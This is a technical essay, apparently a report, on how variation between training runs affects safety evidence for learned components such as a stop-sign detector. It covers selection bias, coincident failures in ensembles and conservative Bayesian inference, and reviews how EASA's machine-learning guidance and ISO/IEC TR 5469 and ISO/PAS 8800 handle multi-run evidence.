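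When a test uses few signs, a detector that doesn't meet the requirement can pass if the developer tests many detectors and selects the best. In the snow test, a detector needed a perfect score on 60 signs to show with 95% confidence that it met the requirement. A detector with a true detection rate of 94% has a 2.4% chance of a perfect score. If the developer tests 30 such detectors and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 52%.

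Williams and Schuler describe the same problem in a drug trial. A statistician runs a planned analysis and finds no effect. The statistician then changes the seed, finds a significant effect and submits that result. Williams and Schuler call this a form of p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis until it gives the desired answer. A developer who retrains with new seeds until one detector passes the final test makes the same error.

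Selection does help when the detectors really differ. If *σ* is the standard deviation due to test noise and *τ* the true standard deviation between runs, and both are roughly normal, the expected true performance of a detector with a given score is

*m* + (*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)) × (score − *m*)

If *τ* and *σ* are both 0.41 points, the best of 30 detectors will score about 1.2 points above the mean, and half of that lead will be real. The developer needs the other 29 scores to work out how much of the lead to discount. Someone who cares only about the deployed detector therefore has a reason to ask for the other runs, unless the developer retests the winner on signs not used in the selection.

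### Programs as random draws

In the 1980s, engineers wanted to know how much more reliable a system would be if it ran several versions of the same program, each written by a separate team. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treated each version as a random draw from all the programs a team might write to one specification. The same mathematics describes training runs, where the seed varies instead of the programmers.

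Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on input *x*. The average of *θ*(*x*) over the inputs that occur in use is the average failure probability of all versions, which may differ from that of any particular version. Eckhardt and Lee compare this with hardware, where an engineer wants to know the reliability of a particular device but usually predicts it from tests on other devices of the same type.

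Two versions drawn independently both fail on input *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². For a random input *X*, the probability that both fail is therefore

E[*θ*(*X*)²] = (E[*θ*(*X*)])² + Var(*θ*(*X*))

If versions failed independently, the probability that two fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. Whenever some inputs are harder than others, the variance in difficulty adds to that probability, so versions fail together more often than they would if they were independent, even if the teams never spoke to each other. A failure by one version suggests that the input is difficult, which makes a failure by the other more likely.

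In the stop-sign example, *θ* is 1 for 20 of the 2,000 signs, ½ for another 100 and 0 for the rest. One detector misses 3.5% of signs on average. Two detectors both miss (20 + 25)/2,000, or 2.25%, on average, which is about 18 times the 0.12% expected if their misses were independent.

An experiment by Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in 27 versions of a program, each run on a million test cases. Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, calculated from the data that a single version failed on 0.070% of cases on average, and a majority vote among three versions failed on 0.0037%. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19, but would have reduced them by a further factor of about 25 if the versions had failed independently at the average rate.

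Lee and Eckhardt also show that such data may be weak evidence about a new version. They stress that, although the million test cases measured the average failure rate of the 27 programs to within about 1%, predictions about the wider population of programmers are not that precise.

### What this means for ensembles of seeds

An ensemble runs several trained models and combines their outputs. If the car accepts a sign when either of two detectors reports it, the share of missed signs in the example falls from 3.5% to 2.25%, but false alarms increase. Adding more detectors cannot bring that share below 1%, because every run misses the same 20 signs.

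A majority vote among three detectors would still miss 70 signs on average. Half the runs miss each of the 100 difficult signs, so the majority also misses each of them half the time. Voting makes the result worse on signs that more than half the runs miss. Eckhardt and Lee showed more generally that, with enough such inputs, a system with many versions can be less reliable than a single version.

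Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulty functions *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ, the probability that one version from each fails on the same random input is

E[*θ*ᴬ(*X*)] E[*θ*ᴮ(*X*)] + Cov(*θ*ᴬ(*X*), *θ*ᴮ(*X*))

The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. Detectors that differ only in seed come from one method, so they share a difficulty function. To lower the covariance, a developer would have to change something more basic, such as the training data or the type of sensor. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way for a real project to justify assuming a negative covariance, so the developer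 would still have to test the combined system.

Repeated debugging may also make versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies the trade-off between the reliability each version gains from debugging and the diversity the versions may lose. If a developer retrained all the detectors in an ensemble on the same photographs of missed signs, the detectors could end up sharing whatever weaknesses remain.

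An ensemble can still protect against an unlucky run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe a hypothetical case in which adding a second version only halves the average failure probability, but makes the failure probability that 99% of systems achieve ten times lower. This happens if the better versions share their faults and the worse ones have extra faults that rarely coincide.

Littlewood and Miller also found an exact duality between choosing an input and choosing a program. If the two change places in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, it gives the probability that one detector misses two random signs. With *p*ₛ as the miss rate of the model from seed *s*, that probability is

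E[*p*ₛ²] = (E[*p*ₛ])² + Var(*p*ₛ)

A miss on one sign makes a miss on the next more likely only if the training runs differ in quality. If they do not differ, testing any run is as informative about the deployed detector's miss rate as testing the deployed detector itself. Only direct tests can show whether the deployed detector is one of the better or worse runs when quality varies a lot.

Littlewood and colleagues favor direct testing for strong claims about one product. They write that the models do not "absolve us of the responsibility to evaluate what has actually been achieved." In the Knight and Leveson data, some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, even though three-version systems were much more reliable on average.

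### Using only the part of a prior that the evidence supports

A beta prior assigns a probability to every range of detection rates, which is more than 30 runs can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as 80% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand. It then uses whichever prior consistent with these beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion after the test.

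Zhao and colleagues give a formula for this that allows for failures during testing. Suppose the other runs justify 90% confidence that the deployed detector misses at most 3% of snow-covered signs, and experience suggests that no detector misses fewer than 1%. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the deployed detector misses at most 5%. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on a single miss rate between 1% and 3%, and the other 10% just above 5%.

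The detector missed two of 60 signs. A detector with a 1% miss rate would do exactly that in 9.9% of tests, and one with a 5% miss rate in 22.6%. The least favourable prior therefore puts the 90% at a miss rate of 1%, which makes the result look like evidence against a good detector:

confidence = (0.9 × 0.099) / (0.9 × 0.099 + 0.1 × 0.226) ≈ 80%

So the test lowers the confidence from 90% to 80%, although the detector scored 96.7%. If the detector had found all 60 signs, the confidence would have risen to 97%.

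Without the assumption that no detector misses fewer than 1% of signs, the 90% could represent detectors that never miss a sign, and a single miss would reduce the confidence to zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find a similar effect when predicting whether software will handle its next demands. After a failure, the method cannot support any useful claim unless the assessor has evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

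Salako and Muhammad also show how optimistic a uniform prior can be. With that prior, software has to handle 4,602 demands without failure before an assessor can claim a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With the least favourable prior that matches those probabilities, the same claim requires 46,861 failure-free demands. Most of the apparent strength of the shorter test came from the shape of the uniform prior, which nobody had justified.

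Conservative inference suits a developer with few other runs, because it does not require a precise mean and spread. The developer still has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems that later proved to be as good as their developers believed, then allowing for doubts about the data. For training runs, the corresponding figure is the share of other runs that met the target in their own large tests.

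### When the next model does not exist yet

If a manufacturer plans to retrain its detector every year, its safety claim may cover models that nobody has trained yet. Direct tests of the current detector do not cover those models, so the manufacturer needs evidence about the training pipeline.

In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can include such a plan in its application to market a device. The plan describes the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

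The later models do not exist when the FDA reviews the plan, so the agency has to judge the process that will produce them. The protocol still includes testing each new version's performance against acceptance criteria that the manufacturer set in advance. Evidence from other runs can therefore support authorising the plan, while direct tests support each release.

The pipeline's quality also affects how far anyone can trust those direct tests. Suppose a test passes 5% of the models that fall short of the requirement and 80% of those that meet it. The share of released models that fall short then depends on how often the pipeline produces such models.

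| Retrained models that fall short | Released models that fall short |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 36% |

The test's 5% error rate is the same for every pipeline, but patients and drivers rely on the models that pass, and a pass is weaker evidence when the pipeline is erratic. The manufacturer can estimate the share in the left-hand column only by training and testing several models.

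Thirty seeds on this year's data may not be enough to predict how next year's retrained detector will perform, because the data will also be different. Retraining on successive years of past data would be a better test. The earlier model's record can help too. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) notes that conservative Bayesian inference can support claims about a new system when there is evidence that it improves on the one it replaces. The manufacturer would have to show that retraining usually improves the detector in the conditions that matter.

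### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by checking which method predicts better. They could train 100 detectors and collect 20,000 photographs of snow-covered signs, enough to measure each detector's true rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point. They would then test each detector on 60 randomly chosen signs and predict its score on the rest, once from that result alone and once by combining it with a prior based on the other 99 detectors' scores on separate signs.

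The prior should improve the estimate if the true spread between runs is well below 2.8 points, the test noise from 60 signs at a 95% detection rate. If the spread is much larger, the prior should make little difference. How often the 95% intervals contain the true rate is more important, because a prior that narrows the intervals but makes them miss the true rate too often would be dangerous in a safety case.

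The researchers should repeat the test after retraining on the next winter's photographs, using the previous winter's runs as the prior. If the intervals still contained the true rate about 95% of the time, a manufacturer could reasonably use old runs as evidence about new models. If the intervals often missed it, each new model would need enough direct tests to be judged without the old runs. A first attempt could avoid training new models by using existing collections, such as McCoy and colleagues' 100 versions of BERT, although a method that worked on sentences might not work on road signs.

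## What European aviation guidance asks about training variation

For aircraft in Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to decide what evidence to accept before anyone has run such an experiment. Its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) lists objectives for developers seeking approval for learned components that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper isn't binding, but it gives applicants an early view of what the agency may expect. Under most objectives, EASA describes an "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence it expects to accept.

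EASA calls this approach learning assurance. It adapts development assurance, aviation's usual method for software, in which the developer tests the product and also shows that each step of development was sound. The method suits aviation because the required failure rates are often too low to demonstrate by testing alone.

The objectives labelled LM cover learning, and those labelled IMP cover converting the trained model into a version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. The table lists the objectives that relate to training variation.

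| Objective | What the applicant has to provide | Does it take several training runs? |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | A limit on the gap between error in development and error in operation, checked on test data | No |
| LM-07-SL | A justified choice of model family and evidence that training is reproducible | Yes, with most of the suggested methods |
| LM-08 | Bias and variance within the limits the applicant has set | Not with the suggested measure |
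| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | In practice, yes |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Evidence that the model's output is stable when its input changes slightly | No |
| LM-13, IMP-10 | Evidence that the model is robust in adverse conditions | No |

### Generalization bounds

In LM-04, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". If *E*ᵢₙ is a model's error on its training data and *E*ₒᵤₜ its expected error in operation, the generalization gap is

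*G* = |*E*ₒᵤₜ − *E*ᵢₙ|

A generalization bound states that *G* is smaller than some tolerance *ε* with probability above 1 − *δ*. EASA defines that probability over the datasets a developer might have drawn, so the definition does not involve the seed.

One classic bound depends on the VC dimension *d* of the model family, which is the largest number of examples that models in the family can label in every possible way. With *N* training examples, EASA gives it as

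*G* < √((*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*)

This bound covers every model in the family, including those from all possible seeds. If it were tight, a developer could estimate each model's operational error from its training error, and repeated training would add little. But for a detector with a VC dimension of one million and one million training photographs, the bound only limits the gap between the two errors to less than 83 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 124 billion photographs. EASA also concludes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data.

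For now, EASA points applicants to bounds calculated from a test set, such as those for the frozen stop-sign detector. These bounds don't depend on the model's complexity, but the developer needs a large test set on top of the training data, and the bounds apply only to the model the developer tested.

In LM-14, EASA asks the applicant to verify the bound on the test set. This works as a check on a bound derived from theory, but it is circular if the bound came from that same test set. The developer would then need a second test set to learn anything new.

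### Bias, variance and reproducible training

LM-07-SL applies to supervised learning (training on labelled examples). In it, EASA asks the applicant to account for the bias-variance trade-off when choosing a model family and to provide evidence that the training process is reproducible.

Both terms come from a simple identity. Suppose that a detector should give a snow-covered sign a confidence of *y*. Over many training runs,

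average squared error = (average prediction − *y*)² + variance of the prediction

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which comes from the error that remains after averaging over runs. If *y* is 1 and half the runs give 0.9 while the other half give 0.3, the average prediction is 0.6. The squared bias is 0.16, the variance is 0.09 and the average squared error is 0.25. When the training data change between runs as well as the seed, the variance has two parts:

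variance = average over datasets of the variance between seeds + variance between datasets of the average over seeds

EASA suggests estimating bias and variance with held-out data, *k*-fold sampling, the bootstrap or the jackknife. All of these except a single held-out set involve training the model repeatedly on different selections of the data. Five-fold sampling, for instance, gives five trained models. The basic jackknife leaves out one example at a time, so a million photographs would require a million training runs. An applicant who follows this advice will have some multi-run evidence, but could still use the same seed for every run. Scores from overlapping training sets also tend to understate the true variance.

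The meaning of "reproducible" is less clear. EASA advises avoiding overly complex models because high variance harms reproducibility, which suggests that retraining should give a similar model. But objective CM-01 also lists reproducibility among the principles of configuration management, and in that field engineers normally use the word to mean rebuilding exactly the same item. A developer could satisfy the second meaning with fixed seeds alone, without learning how much training runs vary.

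The advice on complexity also depends on an assumed link between a model's size and its variation between runs. The comparisons of BERT models and of speech recognisers showed no general rule for this link, so it needs to be checked for each pipeline.

### Why variance on the training data is a different quantity

In LM-08, EASA asks the applicant to show that the selected model's bias and variance meet the requirements. It suggests measuring bias as the mean of the in-sample error and variance as the statistical variance of that error. This variance is different from the spread of scores between runs.

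EASA does not specify what the variance is taken over. Since the text refers to one selected model, the natural reading is variance across the training examples. For a detector that is either right or wrong on each example, with a training error rate of *e*, that variance is *e*(1 − *e*). The assessor can calculate it from the mean, so reporting it adds no information.

On the other possible reading, the developer trains several models and calculates how much their training errors differ. But large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly whichever seed they start from, so these errors may hardly differ. Suppose three stop-sign detectors each get 0.1% of the training photographs wrong, but miss 2, 5 and 24 of the 60 snow-covered test signs. The variance of in-sample error is about 0.001 for each detector on the first reading and zero across the three on the second. An assessor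 could not tell from either figure that the third detector misses far more of the snow-covered signs.

Applicants can still report the spread of test performance. In LM-02, EASA asks them to set their own metrics and acceptable levels for variance and stability before training, so an applicant could include a limit on how much test scores in snow may differ between training runs.

### Stability of the learning algorithm

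LM-11 is the closest EASA comes to requesting multi-seed evidence. In it, EASA asks for an analysis of the stability of the learning algorithms and names changes to the training data, such as replaced examples, added noise or wrong labels, as a possible source of instability. It adds that other sources "may also be considered", including random initialization, optimization methods and hyperparameter tuning. An applicant therefore has to address stability, but varying the seed is optional.

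EASA refers to Section 6.4.1 of a report it wrote with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software, for the changes to the training data, but its sentence on random initialization has no such reference. The report, published in March 2020, came out of a ten-month project on a neural network that guides aircraft to land by sight. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes generalization as one of that project's main subjects, which helps to explain the emphasis on training data.

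Learning theory links the two subjects. Let *zᵢ* be one of the training examples, and suppose the developer replaces it with a fresh example from the same source and retrains. The retrained model has never seen *zᵢ*, so its error on *zᵢ* is on average equal to *E*ₒᵤₜ. The original model did train on *zᵢ*, so its error there is on average equal to *E*ᵢₙ. Therefore

average of (*E*ₒᵤₜ − *E*ᵢₙ) = average rise in the error on *zᵢ* when it leaves the training set

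A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example never raises the error on the example that was replaced by more than *β*. Its average generalization gap is then at most *β*.

This kind of stability does not show whether results vary with the seed. A pipeline could ignore its training data and choose with equal probability between two ready-made detectors, one that finds 96% of snow-covered signs and one that finds 60%. Replacing a photograph would never change the outcome, so *β* would be zero, but half the runs would produce the worse detector. An applicant who changed only the data and kept the seed fixed would find this pipeline perfectly stable.

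When Summers and Dinneen changed one digit of a single initial weight in a deep network, the results varied almost as much as they did with new seeds. An applicant who retrains on slightly different data may therefore unintentionally capture most of the variation that comes from changing the seed.

Whether an algorithm is judged stable also depends on the metric, which EASA leaves to the applicant. An algorithm like Summers and Dinneen's looks stable if the applicant measures accuracy, but unstable if the applicant compares individual predictions.

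EASA writes that "managing the effects" of these changes will support the case that the algorithm is stable and the process is repeatable. An applicant could manage the effect of the seed either by measuring it over many runs or by fixing the seed, but only measurement shows an assessor how much results vary between seeds.

A developer who buys a finished model may be unable to retrain it. In that case, EASA lets the applicant rely on the supplier's documentation for LM-11, but applies the objective in full if the documentation is insufficient. LM-11 applies as usual to a developer who fine-tunes an existing network, as Hawkins's developer does. EASA does not say whether the analysis must cover the earlier training that produced the network, though much of the variation may arise there.

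### Stability of the finished model

In LM-12, EASA uses the word stability for a different property. The applicant has to show that the trained model copes with expected changes in its input, such as sensor noise, throughout its operational design domain. IMP-09 repeats this for the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. If *A*(*D*, *s*) is the model that training produces from data *D* and seed *s*, the two comparisons are

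LM-11: *A*(*D*, *s*) against *A*(*D*′, *s*′)

LM-12: *A*(*D*, *s*)(*x*) against *A*(*D*, *s*)(*x*′)

In LM-11 the developer retrains to get a second model, whereas in LM-12 the developer keeps the weights frozen and changes only the input, from *x* to a slightly different *x*′.

A good result on one is not evidence for the other. Le and Cao's ten digit readers differed only in their seed, but some were provably robust on far more images than others. An applicant who had trained only the most robust one could have presented excellent evidence for LM-12, but a retrained version might have failed the same test.

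LM-13 extends the tests to adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for systems that use cameras. EASA also asks for tests with inputs outside the expected range and with adversarial inputs, which are designed to cause errors. These tests resemble D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests, but EASA asks for them on one trained model, so they cannot reveal differences between training runs.

### What the applicant has to decide

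EASA does not say how many times the applicant should train the model, which statistic to report, whether to give a confidence interval, or how much variation is too much. The applicant defines the acceptable levels, which "generally depend on the use case".

Some freedom is reasonable, because EASA wrote the paper for everything from maintenance tools to landing guidance, and it scales the objectives to how critical the application is. But two applicants could offer very different evidence for the same objective. One might retrain a detector five times with 1% of the labels changed and report that the average score barely moved. Another might train 59 detectors with new seeds and data samples and report the worst score. If every run passes, then at 95% confidence the first applicant can't rule out that 45% of the pipeline's runs fall short, while the second can conclude that at most 5% do.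 The wording of LM-11 would not require an assessor to treat the first analysis as inadequate.

### Closest to the frozen-model view

In its guidance, EASA leans towards asking for evidence about the frozen model. It does not accept systems that keep learning in operation, so the weights stay fixed in use. It asks the applicant to measure performance, input stability and robustness on the trained model, and again on the converted version.

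The development process behind the guidance has the same focus. Cima and colleagues arrange its steps in a W shape. Training ends with "a single trained model", which the developer then evaluates on the test set. They add in a footnote that developers can test several models, but that this needs careful control because it could invalidate the generalization guarantees.

The footnote affects anyone who reports thirty runs on one test set. With 2,000 test signs, the Hoeffding margin for a single detector is 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. For all thirty bounds to hold together at that confidence, the margin grows to 4.0 points. A developer who chooses the deployed model before looking at any test scores can keep the 2.7-point margin for that model and use the other 29 scores only to describe the pipeline.

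LM-07-SL and LM-11 partly accept the view that results should describe many runs. They fit the tradition of development assurance, in which a sound process justifies more confidence than the final tests can alone. However, EASA does not quantify this evidence, and the objectives give no method for combining an LM-11 analysis with the deployed model's test results. The objectives also do not require the applicant to separate real differences between runs from test-set noise, or to treat disagreement between runs in snow as a sign of a missing requirement.

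### What the MLEAP project added

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting the harder objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) divides the work into three tasks, which cover data completeness, generalization, and the robustness and stability of trained models. In the third task, stability means steady performance on corrupted or noisy inputs, as in LM-12. None of the tasks was specifically about variation between training runs.

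That division follows from what EASA had asked for. In its objectives on learning and implementation, EASA says it expects MLEAP to refine the evidence for LM-04, LM-13, LM-14 and IMP-10, but says nothing similar about LM-07-SL or LM-11.

The MLEAP Consortium updated the 2020 report's classification of generalization bounds and warned developers against misreading these bounds. Some of them measure complexity by the size of a network's weights, and the consortium reports that some such measures correlate negatively with generalization. A developer who trained thirty detectors and kept the one with the best value on such a measure could end up with one of the worse detectors. The consortium also lists unsuitable data splits, training objectives and evaluation metrics among common mistakes.

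One of its test cases shows why training variation deserved more attention. The consortium studied speech recognition for air traffic control, with a target word error rate of 10% regardless of noise, accent or speaking speed. In a later experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, changing only the seed changed a speech recogniser's error rate by up to 8.57 percentage points on volunteers' recordings. Their system was different, but a spread close to that size could determine whether a recogniser meets a 10% target.

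### From concept paper to regulation

EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications and acceptable means of compliance for trustworthy AI, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents it as a response to the requirements in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, so it closed in February 2026.

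EASA's public summaries of the proposal do not discuss individual objectives, so it is unclear whether the proposal keeps LM-07-SL and LM-11, merges them with others or drops them. Applicants have some reason not to rely on the old list. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides that invites comments on the proposal, shows that the agency kept some of its ethics objectives unchanged and moved parts of others into the material on human factors and explainability. The agency could have reorganized the learning objectives in a similar way.

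The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, does not list that proposal among recent work or report what commenters said about the first one. It suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants about how they selected and labelled data and how they verified performance, generalization and robustness, but none about how other training runs turned out.

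An industry standard could supply some of the missing numbers. WG-114/G-34, a joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, has been developing one, designated ED-324/ARP6983. In Issue 02, EASA described the standard as still in progress and expected to draw on it to complete the means of compliance. The agency's September 2026 paper does not mention the standard.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes a provision for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. Such data would be direct evidence about one frozen model.

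Extending the guidance to reinforcement learning makes the lack of a specified number of runs more serious. An applicant who based a stability analysis on five runs of such a pipeline could get a reassuring or alarming result by chance, as Henderson and colleagues' experiment showed.

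## What ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 ask about training variation

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), is a technical report that covers AI in safety functions in any industry. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is a publicly available specification that covers road vehicles.

A technical report is informative, so nobody has to comply with it and nobody can be certified against it, as the testing company Nemko points out. A publicly available specification, which ISO can issue ahead of a full standard, can contain requirements that a carmaker has to meet if it claims conformity.

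Both texts are for sale. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces TR 5469 without changes. The free preview of PAS 8800 stops after the introduction and gives only the titles of the remaining clauses, but Hawkins lists many of its requirements in the stop-sign application. He belongs to the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for PAS 8800.

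### Three stages, each with its own criteria

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly, such as a brake that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are enough for Class I but only partly cover Class II. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. A deep network such as the stop-sign detector would most likely be in Class II, where developers use extra verification and other measures to address what the standards don't cover.

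ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses a three-stage realization principle for components that existing standards don't fully cover. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it, and processing inputs to produce outputs. For the detector, this means photographing and labelling signs, training the network, and finding signs in camera images.

At each stage, the developer names desirable properties, chooses methods that address them and derives acceptance criteria, such as a limit on an estimated uncertainty. The developer then has to show, in an overall argument, that meeting these criteria makes the risk acceptable. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, developers can define the properties case by case, so a developer could limit how much detection rates in snow may differ between training runs.

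*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists performance indicators for pixels, images, sequences of images and whole datasets. A limit on variation between training runs would need an indicator for a set of models.

### Random outputs and random training errors

Clause 9.2.4 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, "Non-predictable nature", concerns finished models rather than variation between training runs. It notes that people often call AI outputs probabilistic although the algorithm is deterministic. The outputs seem random because the environment contains more situations than anyone can test.

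Clause 9.3.2 is more relevant. In it, ISO/IEC warns that systematic and random errors can occur during training and lead to violations of safety goals. It advises developers to consider mitigating these errors during training as well as looking for them in later tests. The clause does not define a random training error or give an example.

The missing definition matters because engineers estimate a rate for random hardware failures but try to prevent systematic ones through careful development. ISO/IEC defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar.

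A bad training run has features of both systematic and random failures. The resulting detector misses the same snow-covered sign every time the car passes it, until the developer replaces the detector, so the failure is systematic. But training produces such detectors at random, perhaps once in 20 runs, and the developer can estimate that rate only by training repeatedly.

### Where TR 5469 involves several models

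Clause 9.3.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 concerns whether test results are stable across inputs that a person would group together, such as photographs of a sign in light snow and in heavy snow. The suggested methods include cross-validation and training models of different sizes. Both produce several models, but for purposes other than measuring training variation. Cross-validation is meant to detect overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. The sizes are compared to find a smaller model that still meets the objectives, since large models are, according to TR 5469, prone to excess sensitivity.

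A developer who uses cross-validation only to check for overfitting could overlook a bad run. Suppose five models from one pipeline each score 99.9% on their training data and between 96.3% and 96.7% on held-out data, with an average of 96.5%. Another pipeline has the same training scores, but four of its models score 98% on held-out data and one scores 90.5%. The average gap between training and held-out scores is 3.4 points for both pipelines, so the developer would see the bad run only by looking at the individual scores.

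Clause 9.3.6 covers back-to-back testing, in which developers compare how different versions of a system respond to the same inputs. ISO/IEC warns that comparing versions trained on data from the same source will probably not reveal whether the data cover every hazardous scenario and its variations. The warning applies to detectors that differ only in seed, which can all make the same mistake.

Clause 10.2.4 recommends redundancy, including several independently trained models that are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. That expectation is too optimistic for models that differ only in seed, for the same reason. ISO/IEC also lists ways to make redundant models more diverse, such as using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors, but the list does not include different seeds.

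The same clause raises the question of how much AI technologies trained under the same conditions differ in performance and robustness. A multi-run report could answer it. ISO/IEC raises the question in the context of choosing ensemble members and sets no limit on the difference.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. By the rule of three, though, 3,000 independent simulated encounters without a joint failure would show only that the rate of joint failures is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

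### Statistical evaluation in clause 10.2.5

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes the use of statistical methods from hardware reliability for AI as relatively novel. Clause 10.2.5 explains the approach and gives cross-validation as an example of variation between models, since a network's measured performance can change with the data assigned to each fold. It then describes an evaluation of one system under specified operating conditions. This evaluation gives a confidence interval for the maximum error, assuming the test data are similar enough to the data in use. The clause does not explain how to include the differences between folds in that interval.

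It also advises developers to include rare but dangerous events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency, which can make bad runs easier to spot. For example, if 3% of signs are snow-covered and missing one does five times as much harm as missing any other sign, snow-covered signs would make up 0.15/1.12, or about 13%, of a risk-weighted test.

A detector that misses 40% of snow-covered signs and 2% of the rest would miss 3.1% of signs on an ordinary test and pass the 95% requirement. On the risk-weighted test it would miss 7.1% and fail. The developer would need to report both figures, because the risk-weighted figure does not measure the share of signs the detector misses on the road.

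Two other parts of TR 5469 could be relevant, but ISO/IEC's free previews show only their titles. Clause 11.5.3 is titled "PFMEA for offline training of AI technology". In a process failure modes and effects analysis (PFMEA), engineers record how each step of a process could fail and what would result. A bad random draw would be a natural failure to record for the training step.

Annex C covers verification and validation. Its last heading in the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), is "Reliability and robustness". The annex's headings seem to follow the four questions about data and testing in clause 9.3.3, so this part probably expands on whether results stay stable when the input changes.

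### Functional insufficiencies and the assurance argument in PAS 8800

PAS 8800 extends two existing standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a faulty processor. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where every part works as designed but the design cannot handle a situation safely, as when a detector misses snow-covered signs.

ISO proposes a causal model for tracing such insufficiencies to their sources and derives safety requirements from it. For the detector, snow is the triggering condition. Comparing training runs can help find the root cause, because an error that appears in every run suggests a different source than one that appears in only a few.

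ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for processes and products, because the uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too quickly. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore concentrates on principles for a safety argument specific to each project. Requiring a fixed number of training runs would fit poorly with that approach, although the public parts of the text do not rule it out.

The free preview gives only titles for the clauses on assurance arguments (8), data (11), verification and validation (12) and safety analysis (13), and for clause 15.6, "Principles for data-driven AI model training and evaluation", where a requirement on repeated training might appear. An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft has the heading "Training safety measures", with hyperparameter tuning among its topics.

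None of the requirements that Hawkins lists mentions seeds or repeated runs, though he notes that his example does not address every requirement in PAS 8800. Evidence from several runs would still help a developer meet some of the listed requirements. For example, the developer has to justify the claim that the chosen AI methods can meet the safety requirements. A single good model shows that the methods can succeed, and several runs would also indicate how often they do.

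The developer also has to argue that the chosen design and development measures are effective. Suppose the developer adds snowy photographs and retrains once, and the detector then misses two of the 60 snow-covered signs instead of six. The new photographs may have helped, or the improvement may have come from random variation between training runs. Training several models with the photographs and several without would help distinguish these explanations.

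### Many candidates in BSI's application

Hawkins divides the data into development data for building the models, internal test data for comparing them, and verification data for the final check. His example starts with about 52,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The developer sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing, then removes signs that do not occur in the UK and adds synthetic images where too few show heavy rain.

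Hawkins combines the requirements on missed signs, false alarms and how closely the detector's boxes match the signs into one measure, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Two training runs could therefore score the same even if one misses more signs but places its boxes more accurately. A developer who reports variation between runs would need to show the missed-sign rate separately.

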